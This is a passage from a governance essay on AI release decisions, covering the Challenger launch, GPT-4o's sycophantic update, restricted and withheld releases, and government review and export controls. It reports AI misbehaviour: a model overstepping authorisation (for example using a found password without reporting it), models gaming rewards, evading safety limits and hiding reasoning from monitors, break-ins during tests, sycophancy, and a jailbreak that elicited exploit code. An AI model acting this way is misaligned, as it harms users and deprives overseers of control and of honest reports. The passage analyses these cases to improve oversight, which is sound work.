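Thiokol kept its veto, but the pressure moved to the people who held it. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to prove its boosters were ready, but that evening it found itself trying to prove they would fail, and couldn't. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data to do it. The evidence for launching was also weak. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, cited two tests at 30°F, but neither used a real booster joint. Mason recalled that the managers had also discussed tests in which damaged O-rings still sealed. This evidence would probably not have been enough if Thiokol had needed to show that the seals were safe at the forecast temperature.

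In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, Mason quietly asked during the managers' discussion whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. If each manager had written down a recommendation before Mason spoke, they would have known whether anyone else did.

The objection never reached the people with final authority over the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. When Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11.30 that night, he warned him that NASA could lose the boosters' parachutes in bad weather at sea, but did not mention the possible danger to the crew. NASA's launch criteria included weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the seals.

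The commission that investigated the Challenger accident thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The accident is therefore weak evidence against giving one person the final decision, but much stronger evidence against letting someone lower down settle an objection and report it as closed. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol, their manufacturer, had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching.

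Signatures and committees did not help either. Earlier that month, managers from both Thiokol and NASA had signed a certificate of readiness that did not mention the seals. On the afternoon before the launch, a management team asked its members to call if any problem arose, but nobody reported the problem with the seals.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, not that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The commission's evidence supports part of her account. After earlier damage, NASA had imposed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Someone who saw all six waivers together might have asked whether the constraint still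 had any effect.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also had to choose whether to act on reassuring measurements or on a doubt that experts could not quantify. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' responses to it with responses to the existing version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trial liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

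The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users could therefore do well in the trial by being too agreeable, which was the fault OpenAI needed to find.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the part of training that had kept sycophancy in check. A decision-maker who checked only whether each change had passed its own test would have missed such a combined effect.

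The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. He is right about this launch, but a rule that any tester's unease blocks a release could hold back many sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers sense a problem in 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. In 100 updates, they would flag 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so three-quarters of their warnings would be false alarms.

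That is a good reason to investigate a warning before deciding whether to block the launch. OpenAI has since said it will sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good.

OpenAI could correct this mistake quickly, but it could not have recalled stolen model weights in the same way. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

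In its review, OpenAI openly admits the mistake but doesn't identify who made it. It says only that "we" decided to launch and that, under the new rules, "we" will explicitly approve the model's behaviour each time. Naming the person responsible for that approval would make the promise easier to enforce.

### A disputed legal clearance

A company can also make a bad decision by relying on a clearance that no specialist gave. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip review by a joint safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

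Murati gave a similar account under oath in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had told her the truth about the legal clearance. She did not name the model in the reported exchange, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker had also identified it as GPT-4 Turbo.

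OpenAI does not appear to have answered this claim directly. The testimony came from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI described the lawsuit as an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company. Musk's lawyers had a reason to stress anything that damaged Altman's credibility, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they used Murati's testimony this way.

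The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle what the lawyers had told Altman. He may have misunderstood them, even though Murati believed he was not telling the truth.

An earlier dispute was similar. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker wrote that Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the documents.

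Whatever Altman intended, Murati and Toner each found the problem by checking with the source directly. If they had trusted what they were told, the number of signatures and the size of the board would have made no difference. A company can prevent this kind of dispute by accepting an approval only in writing and directly from the person or body that gives it.

### A procedure for the final decision

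Of the five arrangements, a decider whom a board can reverse keeps most of the advantages of one decider while offering some protection against that person's mistakes. But the board must learn of objections before the launch. A company could also let each specialist impose a short hold, say of two working days. A hold would give specialists more power than a recommendation, but a false alarm would cost only two days. The whole procedure could work as follows:

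1. Each specialist signs a written assessment and recommendation before hearing what the decider or the other specialists prefer. The decider and the board's safety committee receive it at the same time.
2. The decider reads the original assessments, including any dissent, and uses a summary only as a guide to them. To make this possible, each assessment should run to about ten pages, with the full evidence attached.
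3. The decider speaks to the people who object, without their managers speaking for them, and asks what evidence shows that the release is safe. The objectors do not have to prove that it is dangerous.
4. The decider writes down the decision, which assessment it overrules and why. The authors of that assessment confirm that the record describes their objection correctly, even if they still disagree with the decision.
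5. Anyone who signed an assessment can send a dissent straight to the committee. If it concerns severe or irreversible harm, the launch waits until the committee replies in writing.

OpenAI's committee already has part of this channel, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from the safety and security teams as well as from executives. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was a member until September of that year. His departure removed an obvious conflict of interest, but his executives could still leave out of their briefings an objection that he had overruled.

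Directors also have limited time, and the number of dissents would stay manageable if only people who signed an assessment could take one directly to the directors. Other employees would still need a confidential way to report a concern.

The decision record can be short, as in this example of what one might have contained for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has published no such record, and the entries marked with an asterisk are invented.

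| Entry | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision and decider | Release to all ChatGPT users; name of the person responsible* |
| Assessment overruled | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Reason for overruling it | Automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model |
| Does that evidence address the objection? | Not fully: no test measured sycophancy, and user ratings had also shaped the training |
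| Alternative rejected | A week's trial with volunteers* |
| What would reverse the decision | A rise in reports of flattery or harmful agreement* |
| Who can stop the release | The engineer on duty, without further approval* |

The fourth entry is the most useful because an honest answer could have changed the decision. The good scores came from tests of other questions and did not resolve the testers' doubt. Someone who had to write this down would have found it harder to treat those scores as a rebuttal.

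A decider can defeat the procedure by writing the record of the decision after the launch, or by describing every objection as minor. The company should time-stamp the record and let the objectors add their own account. Six months later, the committee can compare the recorded reasons with what happened. One bad outcome may be bad luck, but if the decider keeps overruling the same team and that team keeps being right, the committee should give that team's objections more power.

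### Signs that integration has failed

Some warning signs are visible before any harm occurs:

- A specialist changes a recommendation after a meeting, although nobody has produced new test results. The decider should ask what changed and, if the answer is only that others disagreed, restore the original recommendation to the file.
- Someone tells an objector to prove that the model is dangerous. The chair should put the question the other way round.
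- An approval arrives second-hand, as in "legal is fine with it". It should not count until the lawyer confirms it.
- The file describes an objection as "resolved" without explaining how. The decider should call the person who raised it.
- The company has granted the same exception several times. Before granting it again, the decider should see every previous exception together and either change the rule or enforce it.
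- A concern is missing from the file because it fits none of the listed thresholds. Staff should add it under a separate heading for dangers that the framework does not cover.
- A year of decision records contains no overruled assessment. The specialists may have agreed every time, but it is more likely that someone is settling disagreements before the decider sees them. A director can find out by asking a few specialists what they would have written if nobody else were going to read it.

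## Choosing between full release, restricted release and holding a model back

A decision-maker who has read the assessments can release the model to everyone, switch it off, or choose one of three options in between. Each of the five options addresses some of the specialists' concerns and leaves others open.

| Option | Concern it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Commercial: it reaches the most customers | Misuse by strangers, which the developer may discover only afterwards |
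| Release with functions withheld | Misuse: most users can't get the most dangerous help | Jailbreaks that reach the withheld functions; a model that exceeds its instructions |
| Access for selected organisations | Misuse: the developer knows its users, and defenders get a head start | Stolen or shared accounts; a model that exceeds its instructions |
| Internal use only | Misuse and legal: no customer can abuse the model or sue over it | Escapes, theft of the weights, and use of the model to build its successors |
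| No use | Containment: a model that isn't running can't act | Theft of the stored weights; the loss of every benefit, including safety research on the model |

A developer can combine these options. In November 2026, Anthropic again released one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, each with a different level of safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The right option depends mainly on where the danger comes from. Restricting release to approved users can reduce the risk from hostile customers. It gives little protection if the model itself exceeds its instructions, because the model may do so for an honest customer too.

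### Claude Mythos Preview: partners first

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. The company had originally planned a February release, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), and used the extra months to build safeguards before admitting more users. The partners had roughly two months to fix their software before access widened in June.

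In October, Amodei wrote on X that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who uses Claude, quotes the post. Amodei also cited the delay in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin. Nobody outside the company can check how long the lead was, and Amodei had a reason to emphasize the loss because he was defending Anthropic's record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the choices Amodei listed were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in several of them.

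Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but an unauthorised group reached the model on the day it was announced, according to Tech Trenches. The risk of unauthorised access grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and 95% with 300.

### Gemini 4 Argon: a restriction of 13 days

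Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity specialists. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as writing that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". In early tests, the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, and early access can help defenders find such flaws.

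The terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* address the risk of stolen and shared accounts. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security teams, and can't share or resell it. They must give each user a separate, phishing-resistant login and track what employees do with the model.

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google planned to admit paying software developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan next, but had given no date for a general launch. Soon afterwards, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google also opened the defenders' programme to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the cyber guardrails, according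 to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

Google had said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. Thirteen days may be enough to fix the faults that testers report, but vetted defenders' use of the model is poor evidence of what attackers will try. Any testers who already had the version without guardrails could not have tested the guardrails in their ordinary work. Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. It set a low launch price that would double after 30 November, which encourages people to start using the model in the weeks when Google knows least about how they might misuse it.

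### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault in the model itself

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

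The two goals conflict because persistence can be welcome or dangerous. Suppose a model has to update a database and gets an "access denied" message. A less persistent model stops there. A more persistent one might ask the user for permission, or it might use a password it found in a colleague's files. Training that rewards only finishing the task encourages both responses. Using the password does more harm if the model doesn't report it, because the user won't know to change the password.

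A restricted release would have done little about the model exceeding its instructions, because a hospital that passed every background check would still have the same model. OpenAI could have withheld tool use, but that is largely why customers buy such a model. Holding the model back was an appropriate response to the fault, though customers had to wait for the improvement in persistence.

### Anthropic's pause of general release

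Amodei announced a pause on 30 November in an essay that also proposed new laws. Anthropic took three separate steps, each for a different reason, though much of the press led with a six-week delay in training the company's next model.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can catch up, according to Scripps News, which also quotes Amodei on the resulting "costly delays". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic may therefore be able to release these models without retraining them, once its misuse classifiers improve.

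Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January to work on security and alignment. It assigned more than 100 additional technical employees to safety projects and is building computing systems that protect model weights better. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, although starting training late doesn't have to delay the launch by the same amount.

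Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. The delay slightly limits how fast AI systems can speed up their own development, a danger that exists even if no customer uses the model.

### Employees who doubt that release can be safe

A week before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

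The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety limits. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning from the people and programs that monitor them, or given them misleading explanations.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name the employees. Some also told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and the article includes no direct response from executives. The two dozen employees are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. But their account is consistent with public evidence. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier, and the system card for its predecessor described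 a model that could control what it wrote in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The article is reasonable evidence that some employees at both companies have serious doubts, but weak evidence of how many do.

In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that stricter safety rules might delay future models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", but objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

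Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies would keep their most capable models internal and release narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* adds that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from models they have not released. Mills mentions that OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question more than 150 years old. Mathematics suits this approach because other people can check a proof without trusting the model that produced it. It would be much harder to check a large computer program for a deliberately hidden flaw.

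### Risks that remain inside the company

KTVU lists break-ins in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of them happened during tests, so withholding the models from customers would not have prevented any of them.

A withheld model may also tempt thieves more than a released one, because they can't get the same abilities by opening an account.

Outsiders learn less about a model that a company uses only internally. According to thezvi, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research was moving concerned a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, though thezvi considers the two fairly close in ability. One of Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic is that its "frontier compliance framework", a second set of rules alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Scripps News reports that Amodei has since called for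 legal requirements to assess the risks of models that developers use only internally.

A company that chooses internal use needs written conditions for its own staff that cover which employees may use the model, which systems it may reach, and whether the model may help develop its successor. If the model is too dangerous even for internal use, the company can stop running it, encrypt the weights and require two people to unlock them.

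### Why sceptics doubt the delays

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against trusting Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside the company saw the original November training date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough, and therefore when the delay ends.

According to the blog, there probably was a delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is evidence of a delay, but not of its exact dates or motives.

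Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing other models during the delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) mentions OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among that week's new models, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the same days. These launches reduced the commercial cost of the delays, because customers still had something new to buy. They don't prove that the delays were for show, since a company can honestly find one model safe and another unsafe.

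Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to launches and share sales, though it admits it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of deliberate timing. Anthropic had launches on 22 September and 9 November and a stock-market listing on 19 November, so almost anything it announced that autumn fell within a month of one of them.

The share price doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. Investors may have seen little cost in the delay, but some funds had to buy the stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

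An outside assessor could answer the sceptics' main objection. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If the company gave the evaluators a dated training schedule in advance and records of when the chips started running, they could confirm a delay without revealing anything about the model's design. They could also check compliance with the 14-day rule using logs of which research jobs used the new model.

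### Writing the conditions in advance

The companies have mostly stated their conditions loosely. According to Schenck, Google would widen access to Argon once it was convinced the model was robust enough. OpenAI said it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Each condition depends on the company's own confidence, so nobody else can tell whether the company has met it.

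A useful condition specifies a test result that the model might or might not reach. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, for example, no expert team using the model produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it. If a company writes down beforehand that a 5 would cross the threshold, it will struggle to dismiss that score later.

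The conditions below are for an imaginary model that is good at hacking and sometimes goes beyond its instructions. A "serious overstep" is an attempt by the model to enter a system it has been instructed not to enter. All the numbers are invented.

| Form of release | Evidence needed before it starts | What withdraws access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by 200 employees | The model fails to escape in containment tests | Any unapproved contact with an outside system |
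| 50 vetted organisations | At most one serious overstep in 50,000 internal tasks | Four serious oversteps in a week, or one unapproved user |
| All customers, without the hacking functions | Outside testers fail to reach those functions in 300 hours of attempts | A jailbreak that staff can't block within 24 hours |

**Evidence that widens access.** Suppose the company will tolerate one serious overstep in 10,000 tasks, and its test allows at most one in 50,000. If oversteps are independent, a model exactly at the tolerated limit would have only a 4% chance of passing, while a model five times better would have a 74% chance. A test that allowed no oversteps in 30,000 tasks would be about as strict with the first model, passing it 5% of the time, but would pass the better model only 55% of the time. A perfect record over a short test can therefore be a worse condition than a nearly perfect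 record over a longer one. The longer test is feasible, since OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence must also come from the kind of use that the wider release would bring. Fifty honest organisations can show how often the model goes beyond what its users authorised, but they are unlikely to attack its safeguards, so the company has to pay people to do that before it gives access to users it hasn't vetted.

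Four or more serious oversteps in a week would trigger the withdrawal of access. If the vetted organisations run 10,000 tasks a week and the model is at the tolerated limit, they will see an average of one serious overstep a week, and four or more would occur by chance about once a year. If the true rate rose fivefold, the trigger would have a 73% chance of going off in the first week and a 93% chance within two. Lowering the trigger to three oversteps would raise the first-week chance to 88%, but would cause a false alarm about every 12 weeks. Oversteps may also cluster, for instance when many agents share a faulty instruction, so staff should review the cases before deciding how long to keep access closed.

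When a company restricts access to a model, it should also decide what would restore access, and choose a condition it can meet. The Trump administration's condition for ending Claude Fable 5's suspension was that Anthropic fix a jailbreak. *AI #173* says this is impossible without removing much of the model's ability to code.

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the copies other developers have already made by training their own models on its answers, a process called distillation. Amodei has said he worries less about lost sales than about copies that have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A company that shares this worry should therefore require stronger evidence before it widens access.

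One named person should check the count of oversteps every day, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and neither person's bonus should depend on sales. Selected organisations can help if their contracts require them to track misuse and report it within a day. The person on duty should be able to withdraw access without anyone else's approval. Widening access is a new release decision, so all four specialists need to revise their assessments first.

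Customers will object less to a withdrawal if they have prepared for it. A developer can specify in its contracts what would trigger a withdrawal and keep the previous model running, so that a hospital that loses access to the new model can switch to the previous one the same day. These steps also reduce the pressure on the person who has to withdraw the model.

**When to reopen the decision.** A restricted release should have an end date, perhaps 90 days away, after which access stops unless the decider renews it. Otherwise a temporary arrangement can last for years because nobody is responsible for ending it. Events such as a new model version, a change to a safeguard, or a published jailbreak should reopen the decision sooner.

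A competitor's launch is the hardest event to plan for because it may reduce the marginal risk of a wider release but also increases the commercial pressure for one. Before any such launch, the company should write down whether it would treat one as a reason to widen access, and what evidence about the rival's model it would need.

A model the company holds back also needs a review date. By then, staff may have fixed the fault or found that they can't. If they are still working on it, the record should state what has changed since the last review and who will keep access to the model in the meantime.

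## What governments test and whether they can block a release

No US law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own at the Trump administration's request. The European Commission has had formal power to take models off the EU market since August 2026.

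Most government testing happens by agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing for the United States, and AISI does it for Britain.

| Arrangement | What officials examine | What the company still decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI and AISI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | What to fix and whether to launch | No |
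| US executive order, June 2026 | The most capable models, before release | Whether to take part and whether to launch | No |
| Review of GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | The model, and each customer in the preview | Whether to accept the government's limits | Not in law, but OpenAI waited for clearance |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | How to keep foreign nationals out | Yes |
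| EU AI Act | Compliance and systemic risk | Whether to launch, since no prior approval is needed | Yes, once the Commission demands a measure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing directly; companies arrange their own audits | Whether to launch | No |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI and AISI test safeguards as well as capabilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave both agencies several versions of the classifiers it was building to stop jailbreaks. Their testers found a range of weaknesses before and after launch, which helped the company strengthen the classifiers. But the agencies could not make Anthropic fix a weakness or postpone a launch.

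In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the American arrangement, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Government Collaboration*. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release, ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra.

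### The review of GPT-5.6

The government's review of GPT-5.6 soon went beyond the order. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. OpenAI began with a preview for about 20 organisations, and the government approved each one. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department then cleared a wide release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

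OpenAI could legally have refused the administration's request, but the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so refusing risked a similar order. That risk was probably not the only reason OpenAI agreed, because a source told Axios that the company had already been working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic order. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

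It is hard to establish why officials considered GPT-5.6 safe enough. The model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity were part of the reason for the review, but it is unclear which results satisfied the testers. TechCrunch investigated the question in a July article. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the article as exploring a lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves models.

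During the preview, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a model had to achieve to be cleared. It wrongly predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request until a standard existed. The Commerce Department cleared both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 within weeks. But the complaint was sound, because a company planning its next launch can't tell which result persuaded the officials, so it doesn't know what to test or how much time to allow.

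Astra also went through a voluntary government review before its September launch. Altman called the review a "productive process" when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, interviewed him at a G20 meeting, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick's department runs CAISI, so Altman had a reason to speak well of the review.

### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

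Export controls were the direct cause of Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny them to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

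The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) says that Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the administration and that the White House became concerned about China's access to the model. A senior official gave Fox Business another reason, that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem and damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

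Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the suspension did little to limit attackers.

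Officials still had reason to worry about more than the one technique, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. A small bypass could have been the first sign of a larger one that would give Fable's users Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none existed.

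The order restricted access by nationality, which was a crude way to limit the danger. This made sense if the fear was that China would use the models. It was less suited to preventing the jailbreak, because an American criminal could still try it, while Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have been helping to fix the model, were barred from using it. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

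To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". DW reports that the final clearance came after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. The company has also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

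Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. The June outline commits Anthropic to immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but it sets no score at which a government should suspend a model.

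A developer can prepare for such an order before launch. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify its customers' nationality. A release file should therefore state which groups of customers the company could cut off separately, and how quickly.

### The European Commission's power

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can examine the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also trigger an investigation by issuing an alert.

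Where necessary, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses risks the fines described earlier. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any promises it offers binding. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. By contrast, the letter Anthropic received in June contained no details and took effect immediately, which left the company much less to respond to.

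A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch, so a model could do harm before the Commission investigates it. Any restriction the Commission imposes covers only the European market, so an American developer could keep using the model internally and selling it elsewhere.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

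The accord may still have influenced what companies do. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. thezvi found that plausible, although the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised in September.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks voluntary promises are too fragile, because one company that abandons them can endanger the public. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, so the White House would oppose a federal law that goes much further.

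### Proposals for mandatory testing

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to make testing before release mandatory, but they disagree about what should happen if a model does badly. OpenAI published its plan on 2 June 2026, and Khan (2026) examined it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, a policy research organisation. Amodei published Anthropic's alternative in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before the export controls, and extended it in November.

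| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | A government agency or private organisations it authorises | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| What the government may block | Nothing | A release with unacceptable risks | A release, or a model's training or internal use |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them only if it is at least as strict | States may go further in most areas |

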